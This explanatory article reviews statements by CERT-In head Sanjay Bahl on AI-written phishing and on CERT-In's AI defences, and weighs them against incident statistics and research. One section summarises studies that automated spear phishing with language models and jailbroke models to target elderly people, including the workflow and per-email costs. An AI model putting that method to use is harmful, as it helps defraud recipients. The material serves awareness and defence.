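# Sanjay Bahl on AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI in cyber defence

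## Sanjay Bahl, CERT-In and his statements up to 2024

Sanjay Bahl heads CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, as its Director General. CERT-In is India's national agency for cyber incidents and is part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Since 2025 Bahl has publicly claimed that attackers use artificial intelligence to write fraudulent messages that even careful people believe, and that CERT-In uses it to detect and respond to attacks. How credible those claims are depends partly on what CERT-In can see, and partly on what Bahl was already saying before generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) came into wide use.

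These fraudulent messages are known as phishing, and they pretend to come from a trusted sender to make someone give up a password, money or access. Phishing is one form of social engineering, which means getting into a system by deceiving people instead of breaking software. Malware is software made to damage, spy on or take over a computer, and a vulnerability is a flaw in software or its settings that an attacker can use. "Incident" is a broader term, since the definition in Indian law, as given in Hunton's *India to Require Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Within Six Hours*, begins with "any real or suspected adverse event". CERT-In counts both the incidents that others report and those it finds itself, and many of them may not have been successful attacks.

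### Bahl's posts

On 9 March 2016 the Press Trust of India reported that the cabinet's appointments committee had approved Bahl as Director General for five years. The news appeared at the end of a story that Business Standard published as *Ajay Kumar Singhal appointed Commissioner of Railway Safety* (2016). Bahl may have taken charge some time after the report. A five-year term would have ended in 2021, but he was still giving interviews as Director General in January 2022, and the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, gave him the same title in its newsletter for January to March 2026 (DSCI (2026)). The government must therefore have extended or renewed his term at least once. He still had the title in July 2026. Whether he holds it in December 2026 is unconfirmed, though no successor has been found.

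He is also Controller of Certifying Authorities. The Controller licenses and supervises the bodies that issue digital signature certificates in India, which let a recipient check who signed an electronic document. Bahl appears in an undated staff list on the Controller's website, next to a budget for 2019–2020, so the list is weak evidence that he still holds the post.

Before joining the government, Bahl worked in industry. According to a profile by the National Institute of Securities Markets (NISM), he was global chief security officer of Tata Consultancy Services, chief security officer of Microsoft in India and chief information officer of the telecoms firm Hughes Tele.com. Earlier, he ran large software projects in Jakarta and New Delhi.

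### What CERT-In does

CERT-In has existed since 2004. According to Pereira's *CERT-In Chief Reveals Spurt in Cybersecurity Incidents in India*, a 2008 amendment to the Information Technology Act made it the national agency for collecting, analysing and passing on information about cyber incidents. A notification of 27 October 2009 formally appointed it under section 70B of the Act, according to the opening of CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022).

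CERT-In's mandate covers preventing attacks, monitoring threats and coordinating the response to incidents. The agency collects reports, works with affected organisations to contain the damage, and warns others who may be exposed to the same threat. According to the Press Information Bureau's *CERT-In* (2026), in 2025 it handled over 2.94 million incidents and issued 1,530 alerts, 390 notes on vulnerabilities and 65 longer advisories. It also ran 122 drills with about 1,570 organisations. Some were tabletop exercises, in which managers talk through an imagined attack. Separate teams for finance and for power do similar work in their own sectors.

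Two of CERT-In's operations affect what Bahl can know. The Cyber Swachhta Kendra tracks devices infected with malware and offers free tools to clean them. The National Cyber Coordination Centre monitors Indian cyberspace "at metadata level", meaning data about communications, not their content. Metadata can show that an office computer has contacted a known malicious address, but not who or what wrote the email that began the attack. For that, CERT-In needs the email itself, and even then the text may not show whether a person or a machine wrote it.

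CERT-In is neither a police force nor an intelligence service. Bharadwaj (2025) points out in *Mapping India's Cybersecurity Administration in 2025* that it has no enforcement or investigative functions. India's states are responsible for policing, and the home ministry's Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre helps their forces work together, gathers evidence and supports investigations. The National Technical Research Organisation, which reports to the national security adviser, handles signals intelligence and houses the centre that protects critical information infrastructure. Responsibilities were unclear until September 2024, when the government amended its rules on the division of work to give "cybersecurity" to the IT ministry and "cyber crime" to the home ministry.

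According to the Press Information Bureau, CERT-In helps police with forensics, so it sees more of some criminal cases than a service that only issued warnings would. But it does not arrest or question suspects, and a confession or a seized laptop is often the most direct proof of how an attacker worked. When Bahl describes attackers' methods, he relies mainly on incident reports, monitoring and CERT-In's forensic help to others.

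### The six-hour rule

Many of those reports reach the agency because the law requires them. Section 70B allows CERT-In to demand information and give directions, and on 28 April 2022, under Bahl, it used that power to set a six-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents. The earlier standard was "within a reasonable time".

The duty applies to service providers, intermediaries (firms that carry or host other people's data), data centres, companies and government organisations. Internet Society's *Internet Impact Brief* (2022) described a duty to report any cyber incident. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2022) read the Directions as covering only the types of incident listed in an annex, among them targeted scanning of critical networks, the compromise of critical systems and unauthorised access to data. The narrower reading is better because the annex exists to list reportable types, though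 the list is broad. The reporting period starts when the organisation notices the incident or is told of it, so a company that discovers a months-old intrusion on Monday morning is on time if it reports by Monday afternoon. Failure to comply could then bring up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees, or both, according to Mondaq's *An Overview on the CERT-In Cyber Security Directions 2022*. The Directions were due to take effect on 27 June 2022.

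Some researchers and security experts immediately welcomed the rule as a protection for consumers, while others thought it too strict. Dissent (2022), in *CERT-In's directions on reporting data breach will hold companies accountable*, called it "well-intentioned, but possibly unrealistic". That doubt rested partly on a confusion in the news report Dissent was commenting on, which described a duty to report "incidents of cybersecurity vulnerabilities". The phrase confuses an event with a flaw, and having to report every flaw within six hours would be a very different requirement.

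The objection in LiveLaw's *How To Comply With CERT-In's New Six-Hour Time Frame* is harder to dismiss: not every company can build the capacity to collect, store and manage the data needed to report so quickly, and the limit was aggressive compared with standards elsewhere. A bank with a security team on duty all night can meet it, but a small firm may spend its first six hours working out whether anything has happened. The argument for fast reporting is that an attack on one organisation is often the first sign of an attack on many, and a warning that arrives after three days may be too late to help the others.

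CERT-In replied to the queries with *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022*. The document's stated aim was to help those affected understand the Directions better and so secure compliance. CERT-In added that the answers were not a legal document and did not change the Act or the rules under it. The deadline stayed in place, and Bharadwaj still described it as six hours in September 2025. The telecommunications department also set a six-hour limit in the security rules it issued for telecom companies in November 2024.

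A duty to report can raise incident counts even if the threat hasn't changed, but the annual figures show no obvious jump when the rule was introduced. According to LiveLaw, CERT-In counted 1.402 million incidents in 2021 and 212,000 in the first two months of 2022. The 2022 figure is a pace of about 1.27 million a year, slower than in 2021, although the article presents both figures as signs of rising cybercrime. Bharadwaj gives totals of 1.3 million for 2022 and 1.5 million for 2023. Companies may have been slow to comply, or most of the count may have come from CERT-In's own tracking. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

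### The January 2022 interview

Three months before the Directions and ten months before the release of ChatGPT, Bahl spoke at some length to The Week, an Indian news magazine. The resulting article, *We regularly warn of impending threats, says Sanjay Bahl, DG, CERT-In*, is a useful baseline because he went through the threats sector by sector and AI appears nowhere in the published excerpts.

Bahl's best-known figure from the interview appears under three names, and only "incidents" matches what CERT-In counts. The magazine's introduction quotes him as saying that India "battled more than 11 lakh cyberattacks" (1.1 million) in 2021 up to 15 October. In the interview itself, he was asked about "cyber breaches" and answered that more than 1.1 million *incidents* "were tracked and reported", after around 1.15 million in all of 2020. The number itself is credible, since 1.1 million by mid-October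 is a pace of about 1.4 million a year, very close to the total that LiveLaw later gave for 2021.

Asked about finance, Bahl sorted the attackers into state actors, cybercriminals, hackers and rogue insiders. The methods he listed included ransomware (malware that locks up data until the victim pays), business email compromise (posing as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment) and spear-phishing (phishing tailored to a particular person). He also named attacks through suppliers, data leaks, botnets and fake mobile apps. In health care, CERT-In had seen ransomware, phishing emails and fake Covid apps. Deceptive messages were already a routine part of his account of the threat, but he did not yet describe any change in how attackers wrote them.

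Bahl compared the spread of computer infections to that of Covid. He said a person with the virus passed it to three or four others, while an infected computer system would have a "higher strike rate" because society is so interconnected. He imagined a "cyber pandemic" in which systems shut down one after another, with worldwide losses in the trillions of dollars. He did not say how many systems one infected machine would reach, and the number would vary enormously between types of malware. The analogy fits malware that copies itself across a network better than it fits phishing, where each message still has to persuade a reader. Bahl linked AI to this kind of persuasion in October 2025.

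He also said cybercrime would grow because fraudsters "will always be two steps ahead of us" and were pooling their skills, with someone who knew hosting teaming up with someone who ran malware. This 2022 forecast did not mention AI, so a later rise in incidents would, by itself, fit his explanation as well as one based on AI.

CERT-In's defences, as he described them, relied on training and conventional automation. The agency had invited more than 400 people from over 135 power-sector organisations to an exercise in which board members faced a ransomware attack followed by a temporary collapse of the grid. Its threat-intelligence platform used STIX, a common format for describing threats, and TAXII, a common way of sending those descriptions between computers. Together they let organisations share warnings in near real time without retyping them, which does not require AI. The Week, not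 Bahl, reported in its introduction that CERT-In was training users in defensive techniques based on a new framework from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, with funding from the US National Security Agency.

Bahl was already speaking of a spurt in incidents in 2019, at an industry summit in Mumbai, as Pereira reported. A year earlier, he spoke at a conference of anti-virus researchers. Judging by the headline of Rai's article, *Cybersecurity Needs to be a Built-in Process*, his theme was that security should be built in from the start and not "bolted on top".

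It is unclear what Bahl said about AI in 2023 and 2024, the first two years of widespread chatbot use, so the change in his view since the 2022 interview can be dated only to some point before October 2025.

### How his words have survived

Bahl's views are known mostly through other people's writing, and some kinds of source record his exact words more reliably than others. News agencies reported his live remarks on phishing in October 2025. The quotations in such reports are probably close to what he said, but the reporter chose them and wrote the sentences around them. Without a recording, readers cannot recover a qualification that the reporter left out.

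Official summaries are a less reliable guide to his wording. Government press officers write them to present an agency's work, usually favourably, and may merge several speakers' remarks into a single official account. The Press Information Bureau explainer is good evidence of what the government claims for CERT-In, but it does not quote or name Bahl, so its views should not be attributed to him.

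The fullest later statement is an interview that a paid newswire carried in December 2025. Interviews of this type often go through the subject's office before publication. If this one did, the wording is probably what Bahl wanted in print, but it is unlikely that anyone pressed him for evidence. The Week's interview is useful because it sets out questions and answers, but the magazine published edited excerpts and shifted from "incidents" to "cyberattacks" within a single page.

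## 2025: his warnings about AI-written phishing and rising attacks

On 7 October 2025 Bahl told an audience at the Global Fintech Fest, a financial technology conference in Mumbai, that AI was making phishing harder to recognise. The Press Trust of India (PTI) covered the session, and its story ran unedited as The Week's *AI making phishing attempts more targeted CERT-IN chief* (2025). He made three claims:

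- Attackers adopt new technology before anyone else. "The malicious actors are the first ones who start using technology," he said, and gave phishing as his example.
- AI has removed the signs by which attentive people used to recognise phishing. Now "even they are being fooled", he said, because AI has made the messages so polished that "you cannot figure out" which ones are phishing.
- Attacks will keep increasing as new technologies arrive.

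The prediction about rising attacks survives only in PTI's paraphrase. The story gives no figures or cases to support any of the three.

The idea that attackers move first resembles Bahl's January 2022 remark that fraudsters would always be two steps ahead. It is too strong as a general rule, since email providers were using machine learning to filter spam years before chatbots could write it. It fits phishing better, because a criminal can try a new chatbot the day it comes out, while a bank usually has to test and approve a new tool first.

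Bahl was talking about AI-written messages, and no public remark of his on AI-written malware has turned up. CERT-In had covered the subject in April 2025, in a joint report with its finance team and the security company SISA on threats to the financial sector. According to BOOM, an Indian news site, the report described attackers using the chatbots FraudGPT and WormGPT to write flawless phishing emails and generate malware. The report is not evidence of Bahl's own view.

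### What AI changes in a phishing email

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) notes that knowledgeable users could once spot less sophisticated attackers by their poor grammar and obvious inconsistencies. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, write clean prose by default, so those errors disappear.

Models also make it cheap to tailor a phishing message to one person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues describe a tool they built to automate the whole process. It searched the web for a named person, usually reading two to five sources, and summarised the results in a profile. A language model then used the profile, along with instructions based on research into persuasion, to write an email that might mention the target's latest project. The tool sent the email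 with a link unique to that person, so the researchers could see who clicked. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes each, most of it research. The automated version cost about four cents an email.

AI also lets fraudsters write in languages they don't know, so one who knows no Tamil can now write to a pensioner in Chennai in Tamil. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, point out that models can translate a message fluently, adapt it to another culture and keep up a trust-building conversation for days or weeks. They worked only in English, so their results don't show how much these abilities would help an attacker in India. They also note that a model can word every email differently, which defeats filters that look for known malicious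 text.

But better writing doesn't give a fraudster control of a bank's real web domain or published phone number, so checks based on those still work. A recipient can inspect the full sender address, type the website's address instead of following the link, or call the supposed sender on a number they already have. Heiding and Lermen recommend cryptographic sender authentication, which verifies that a message comes from the claimed sender. Multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity, can protect an account even after its owner has given away the password. According to Outlook Business' *AI Cyber Risks Surge*, CERT-In later recommended multi-factor login.

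Checking the sender's address fails if the attacker has taken over a real colleague's account. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* examines this situation. A phone call to the colleague would still expose the fraud. In the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, participants most often cited the sender as their reason for suspecting an email. The researchers also tested the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a detector. It flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and often cited details of the sender. Bahl's "you cannot figure out" is therefore a fair description of an email's text, but too strong for the email as a whole.

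### How often people click

Claims about AI and phishing usually start from the same experiment. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and split them at random into four groups. The control group received an ordinary spam email, which the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. Another group received an email by human experts offering research work, broad enough to suit everyone in the group. The other two groups received AI emails tailored to each recipient, and for one of these groups a person could correct the AI's work before it was sent. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports the same results.

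A much larger test followed at TU Braunschweig, a German university, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers targeted the university's 7,741 employees as part of its regular awareness training. They used open models on their own machines to tailor emails to 3,310 people with some public information online. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote the emails to 100 others by hand, with five minutes of research and two of writing for each.

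| Email | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | not tested | 3.7% |
| Tailored, human-written | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored, AI-written | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored, AI-written with human help | 56% | not tested |

In the 2024 figures, phishing emails written by AI and by human experts both had a 54% click rate, while adapted spam had 12%. People often misread these figures, as in Misbahuddin's training slides, *AI-Powered Manipulation*, which give a 54% click rate for AI phishing "vs 12% for human-crafted emails". Each group had only about 25 people, so 54% means 13 or 14 of them clicked. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points between AI and human experts.

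Neither study suggests that polished AI prose is more persuasive by itself. At the German university, the generic AI email did about as well as the generic human one, but the comparison isn't exact because one was a survey invitation and the other a password reset. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* reports a similar result among roughly 9,000 employees of an educational organisation, where AI-written emails worked at least as well as human-written ones.

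Tailoring makes a bigger difference. Czybik and colleagues report that it almost tripled the click rate, but the true effect is probably smaller. Most people who received generic emails had no public information online, and they may have been less active users. Among the small groups who did have such information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on a generic email, which is closer to the 10% for tailored ones. More information did not help the attacker. Over 12% of people with small or medium profiles clicked on tailored AI emails, compared with 6.3% of those with the largest profiles.

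The two studies reached different results on whether AI can match a skilled person at tailoring phishing emails, likely in part because they used different models. The 2024 experiment used a leading commercial model, while the German one used models that an attacker could run privately. The human emails also differed. The experts in 2024 wrote one message for a whole group, while the German researcher wrote to each person separately. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier test with 112 people in which GPT-4's emails reached click rates of up to 44%, against up to 79% for the best human ones. Models have been improving quickly, and those in all these experiments are old by late 2026, so current ones would probably do better.

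Two other studies offer limited support for Bahl's warnings. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people clicked. This shows that AI can deceive some older people, but the study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI deceives more of them than human writers do. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written messages as less suspicious than real phishing emails. That supports Bahl, but the participants were rating emails in a study rather than working through a full inbox, and the researchers did not measure clicks.

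The experiment on German staff comes closest to testing the "reasonably attentive" people Bahl described. The staff had received training material and a warning about a week before the first phishing emails went out. One in ten still clicked on a tailored AI message, and some of the others may never have opened it. A click is only the beginning of an attack, and neither of the two main experiments measured how many people would have gone on to give up a password or money.

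The evidence that AI makes phishing cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it makes phishing more convincing. At seven minutes an email, the German researcher took almost 12 hours to write 100 emails, which got 24 clicks. Writing to all 3,310 people would have taken about 386 hours, or nearly ten working weeks. The AI wrote to all of them for about three cents each and got 330 clicks. An attacker who uses AI can therefore accept a lower success rate and still catch far more people. Bahl emphasised how perfect the messages had become, but the larger change may be that criminals can now afford to send ordinary people the tailored messages they once kept for valuable targets.

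### Four incidents a minute

At another 2025 event, a panel on cybersecurity and AI, Bahl said CERT-In had about two incidents a month when it started in 2004. About ten years before the panel, he said, it had five or six an hour, and "now we have four incidents per minute". The Economic Times reported his remarks in *Need to Use AI to Sharpen Cybersecurity*. The surviving copy is undated, but another panellist described the attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer and Harrods as recent, which points to the middle of 2025.

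These rates closely match the official counts. Four a minute is about 2.1 million a year, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (2025) gave parliament a total of 2,041,360 for 2024, or 3.9 a minute. An earlier answer from the IT ministry put the 2015 total at 49,455, or 5.6 an hour. Bahl was probably using figures for 2024, the last full year, because the 2025 rate was well above his. ThePrint's *Delhi tops cybersecurity incidents as cases double nationwide since 2021* (2026) gives a 2025 total of 2,944,248, or 5.6 a minute.

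A later answer to parliament gave lower figures. Hindustan Times' *24.38 lakh cyber security incidents reported in 2025* (2026) gives 2.438 million incidents for 2025 in its headline and 2.428 million in its summary. The ministry's original answer could not be found, so it is unclear which figure is right, or why both are about half a million below the earlier total. The later answer may have covered a narrower set of incidents.

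| Year | Total given by March 2026 | Total given in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,592,917 | 1.146 million |
| 2024 | 2,041,360 | 1.873 million |
| 2025 | 2,944,248 | 2.428 or 2.438 million |

The choice of series matters when looking for an effect of AI, because growth sped up from 28% in 2024 to 44% in 2025 in the higher series but slowed from 63% to about 30% in the lower one.

Both series show a rise, but AI can't be the whole explanation, because the steepest increases came before chatbots. CERT-In's count nearly quadrupled between 2017 and 2018, from 53,117 to 208,456, and nearly tripled between 2019 and 2020. It grew 28-fold from 2015 to 2022, then roughly doubled over the next three years, when chatbots were in wide use.

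Bahl himself has offered other reasons. In 2019 he told a conference that CERT-In had gone from one response every ten minutes in 2015 to one every two and a half minutes. Pereira reported that he took this as a sign that reporting, awareness and use of technology had all increased. At the 2025 panel he again said that attacks had risen along with companies' reporting since the six-hour rule.

The number of potential victims has also grown. India had about 1 billion internet connections in 2025, up from 251.5 million in March 2014, according to the Press Information Bureau. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told parliament in 2023 that attacks had become more likely as more Indians came online (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *Cyber Attack Incidents*, 2023). But connections only quadrupled, while incidents rose about 60-fold between 2015 and 2025, so the growth in users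 cannot account for most of the increase. Wider detection probably explains much of the rest. According to government figures, CERT-In's malware-tracking centre now covers 98% of India's digital population, and every infected device it finds can add to the count.

The total is an especially poor guide to phishing, because phishing could have doubled or halved in 2022 and barely changed it. CERT-In handled 1.39 million incidents that year. Of these, 875,892 were vulnerable services, which are exposed weaknesses that may never have been attacked, and another 324,620 were network scanning or probing. After subtracting malware and attacks on websites as well, at most about 7,200 incidents could have been phishing, roughly half of one per cent of the total.

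Bahl's prediction that attacks would keep increasing has been right so far, at least by CERT-In's count. Banking and healthcare together had 604,588 incidents in 2025 and 367,462 in the first half of 2026, according to Outlook Money (2026). If the second half of the year matches the first, the 2026 total will be about 22% higher than in 2025. But the count had been rising for most of the previous decade, so his prediction was likely to be right with or without AI.

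At the panel, Sundar Balasubramanian of the security company Check Point said that a deepfake video now cost as little as ₹8 to make in India, and that the share of attacks using AI was rising dramatically. Subra Kumaraswamy of Visa said that attackers were using AI agents to find flaws in code. Bahl's quoted remarks from the event do not mention AI.

### Operation Sindoor

Bahl also told the Mumbai conference that India had faced "coordinated attacks" during Operation Sindoor, its strikes on Pakistan in May 2025. He said these included misinformation, disinformation, website defacements and phishing, but "there was nothing which went through, there was no material damage to anything." He credited years of preparation, drills, round-the-clock monitoring for unusual activity and early reports under the six-hour rule.

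"Nothing went through" is harder to defend than "no material damage", because a website defacement succeeds as soon as the attacker changes the page, even if the owner restores it within minutes. Bahl may have meant that CERT-In stopped the attempts before any page changed, or that the defacements did no lasting harm.

There is little outside evidence, and it contradicts the stronger claim. Lisianthus Tech, an Indian security company, published a report in August 2026 that counted nearly 1.5 million attempted attacks during the operation. About 150 of them reportedly compromised a system, according to *India records over 265 million cyberattack attempts* (2026), a news agency story carried by Prokerala. That is one success in 10,000 attempts, which is a good result for the defenders but not zero. The claim that there was no material damage could still be true if the 150 were mostly minor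 websites. The company sells security services and has a commercial interest in making the threat look large, just as CERT-In has an interest in making the defence look successful. No independent investigation that would settle the matter has come to light.

PTI reported these attacks alongside Bahl's warning about AI-written phishing, but he did not say that any of them used AI.

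## December 2025 to November 2026: AI in CERT-In's own defence work

Two months after his warning in Mumbai, Bahl spoke about CERT-In's own use of AI to visiting journalists from Europe, America and Central Asia. CERT-In and India's foreign ministry held the session on 12 December 2025, according to Digital India's *CERT-In hosts visiting foreign journalists for an interaction on India's cybersecurity framework*. Bahl called AI a double-edged sword that helps both defenders and attackers. He said CERT-In uses AI-driven analytics and automation to detect, prevent and respond to incidents in real time, and is developing countermeasures against attacks that use AI.

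The wording may be a press officer's. Free Press Journal's *CERT-In Strengthens India's Cybersecurity Landscape Through Research, Partnerships, & AI Innovation* (2025) cites an official statement and never quotes Bahl directly. The Statesman's *CERT-In hosts foreign journalists for interaction on India's cybersecurity framework* has nearly the same sentences, so the two reports probably come from the same source.

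Bahl also told the journalists that India had reported 147 ransomware incidents in 2024, and that CERT-In had greatly reduced their impact. Those were well under one in 10,000 of the incidents CERT-In counted that year, though a single ransomware attack can shut a hospital. The published accounts don't include how long the victims were offline, how much they lost, or how similar victims fared without CERT-In's help, so an outsider can't check the claim. Bahl credited the reduced impact to intelligence sharing and forensic work, so even if he is right, it isn't evidence that the agency's AI works.

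### The December interview and the guidelines

About a week before the briefing, several outlets carried an interview with Bahl. UNI's *India Can Become THE Global Leader in Cybersecurity* labels it a press release from PNN, a paid newswire. MyNation's article of the same title (2025) has the same questions and answers.

Asked how CERT-In was preparing for threats from AI, quantum computing and advanced automation, Bahl said it was "publishing extensive technical guidelines and whitepapers" and listed seven subjects, including smart cities, satellites, drones and the security of AI systems. He named no AI tool, but this doesn't prove that CERT-In had none, since he may have taken the question to be about helping other organisations prepare.

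He came closer to describing a tool when the interviewer asked about the six-hour rule, saying, "With continuous monitoring and advanced analytics, we detect anomalies early". "Advanced analytics" could mean machine learning or ordinary statistics. He also said that CERT-In uses some tools built by startups, so it may have bought some of its AI instead of building it. According to NeGD (2026), he stressed awareness and prompt reporting as the way to prevent fraud, phishing and deepfakes when he addressed the public on a government online safety programme in January 2026.

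Much of the AI work that Bahl cited in the interview is about protecting AI systems from attack rather than using AI to catch attackers. He mentioned a joint risk analysis with France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, which published it in February 2025 as *Building Trust in AI through a Cyber-Risk-Based Approach*. CERT-In was one of several international partners that signed it. According to the Press Information Bureau, the paper recommends a risk-based approach to AI and its supply chain. Such an approach generally puts the strongest protection where a failure would do the most harm.

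Organisations often don't know what their software contains. CERT-In's guidelines of July 2025 address this with "bills of materials", or lists of components, for software, hardware, cryptography and AI. An AI list might record the model, the data behind it and the software libraries it needs. If someone finds a flaw in one of those libraries, a bank with an up-to-date list can quickly check whether its customer chatbot uses it, instead of having to search or wait for its suppliers to answer. CERT-In's *Vulnerability* page now also links to guidelines on auditing the security of AI systems.

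Bahl also cited a training certificate, the Certified Security Professional in Artificial Intelligence (CSPAI), which CERT-In launched with SISA in September 2024. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, later told parliament that the programme teaches security professionals to secure AI systems and deal with AI-related threats, as ANI reported in *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada* (2026). Neither man is reported to have said how many people hold it.

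### How anomaly detection works

CERT-In has not explained how its "advanced analytics" find anomalies, but such systems generally work in four steps.

1. The software learns a baseline of normal traffic. In a district office, that might be 40 computers that mostly contact the same few hundred addresses and go quiet after seven in the evening.
2. It compares new traffic with the baseline and flags departures, such as a computer that starts sending large files to an unfamiliar server at 3 a.m.
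3. It ranks the alerts. The 3 a.m. transfer would rank above a clerk working late, and higher still if another organisation had already reported the same server.
4. An analyst checks the highest-ranked alerts and warns the office, or the system sends the warning automatically.

All of this can work on metadata, which is what CERT-In's National Cyber Coordination Centre monitors. A fixed rule can catch the 3 a.m. transfer, but machine learning is more useful when what counts as normal depends on many things at once. Both methods flag unusual behaviour, most of which is harmless. Machine learning may also miss an intruder who was already active while the software learned its baseline.

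Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system checks a million connections a day, of which 100 are malicious, and catches 95 of those. The table compares the results if it wrongly flags 1% of harmless connections with the results if it wrongly flags 0.1%. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Per day | 1% of harmless connections flagged | 0.1% flagged |
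|---|---|---|
| Real attacks flagged | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 8.7% |

In the first case, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm, the day's false alarms would occupy more than 100 people for an eight-hour shift. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would hardly change that number, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce it to about ten. Good ranking also helps, because analysts can start with the alerts most likely to be real.

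False alarms matter even more when a system acts without human approval. An unnecessary warning email wastes a few minutes, but a system that blocked every connection it flagged would cut off 9,999 harmless ones a day in the first case. Bahl's phrase "in real time" could describe either warnings or automatic blocking, and he is not reported to have said which CERT-In uses.

CERT-In does not appear to have published detection or false-alarm rates for any of its AI systems. The Press Information Bureau's account of its work in 2025 gives the number of alerts, drills and trained staff, which doesn't measure how accurate its software was. Outsiders may also struggle to get accuracy figures through India's Right to Information Act. When someone asked in September 2025 about complaints against a mobile app, CERT-In refused, citing Section 24 of the Act, which exempts listed security and intelligence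 organisations from most requests. The Central Information Commission's *Kamal Saini vs Ministry Of Electronics & Information* (2026) records the refusal.

### The July 2026 statement to parliament

On 30 July 2026 Prasada told parliament that CERT-In had deployed "AI-driven situational awareness systems" to detect malicious domains and phishing, a more specific account than Bahl had given. A domain is the name in a web address, and fraudsters often register one that resembles a bank's. Software can look for warning signs such as a misspelt brand name, a very recent registration or a server that has hosted other fraudulent sites. Prasada didn't say which signs CERT-In's systems use.

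This approach suits the problem Bahl described in October 2025, because better writing in a message doesn't change the age or authenticity of the domain it links to. Domain checks are less useful when a message contains no link, as when a fraudster posing as a supplier asks for payment into a new account.

The systems predate July 2026. According to the Press Information Bureau, the World Economic Forum had already highlighted them in its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, in almost the same words that Prasada used, so they may be what Bahl had in mind at the December briefing. The Forum's praise is some evidence that the systems exist, but the Bureau cites no test of their accuracy.

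Prasada also said CERT-In runs an automated platform for sharing tailored alerts with organisations in many sectors. He did not describe this platform as AI, and the automated sharing Bahl described in January 2022 did not need AI.

The rest of the statement was mostly about people. In June and July 2026 CERT-In ran ten exercises on the theme "Building Resilience against Frontier AI-driven Cyber Threats", with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations, or about four from each, in sectors including power, banking, health and space. A better measure of the exercises' value than attendance would be whether the same teams contained a simulated attack faster the next time.

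Prasada's list of publications included a white paper on attacks against application programming interfaces, the connections through which programs exchange data. CERT-In wrote it with Mastercard in August 2023, more than two years before Bahl's briefing, and it covered how AI could be used to reduce such attacks.

### Searching code with AI

During 2026 the IT ministry also began using AI to find flaws in software before attackers did. In April the American company Anthropic had announced Mythos, a restricted AI model that was very good at finding and exploiting such flaws. India wanted access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted partners. A few unnamed Indian organisations had joined by June, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), but US export restrictions then delayed access to the newer Mythos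 5.

While the ministry negotiated, it used other models. S. Krishnan, its most senior civil servant, told an industry summit that it could now test critical code with models "currently around 60-70% as capable as Mythos" (Gupta, *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, 2026). On 13 July he said that CERT-In had set up a sandbox, or "war room", where it used these models to examine code, find vulnerabilities and fix them (IANS, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*, 2026). A sandbox is an isolated environment where a test can go wrong without damaging live systems. Krishnan called the work a "dry run" for Mythos.

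It's unclear what the 60 to 70% measures. If it is the share of Mythos's findings that the substitutes would also find, they would miss three or four in every ten, perhaps including the most difficult. It could also be a benchmark score or an official's rough estimate. In the published reports, Krishnan did not name the models or say how many flaws they had found.

Two weeks later, Prasada said CERT-In was offering AI-enabled checks of public-facing digital assets, such as websites, in a sandbox. He was probably referring to the same facility. ANI's *India Steps Up Cyber Defence Against AI-Enabled Threats* (2026) gives the ministry's account of the checks, also without results.

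The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). On 3 November, unnamed IT ministry sources told PTI that CERT-In had gained access to Mythos and would begin experimenting with it, as reported in Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). "We will slowly route anything we want to test", they said, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

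The sources did not explain what harm they feared from the cure. They may have feared that sending code to a foreign company's model could expose weaknesses in government systems, or that a hurried repair could break the service it was meant to protect. These are good reasons for caution, but flaws that Mythos could have found will remain unfixed longer while CERT-In goes slowly. CERT-In was only starting with Mythos in November 2026, so the model played no part in the AI defences that Bahl had described eleven months earlier.

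### Finding flaws and fixing them

Finding flaws quickly helps only if someone then fixes them, and Nisarga Adhikary, a 19-year-old security researcher, has accused CERT-In of being slow to get that done. He says he told the agency in February 2026 about serious vulnerabilities in the website that examiners use to mark scanned answer sheets for the Central Board of Secondary Education, a national school board. NewsX reported that, by his account, several were still unresolved when he described them in a blog post on 22 May. On X he wrote that he had reported them to CERT-In, "but they were unable to patch most of them", according to News Arena India's *19-yr-old claims to have hacked CBSE website, says warned earlier* (2026).

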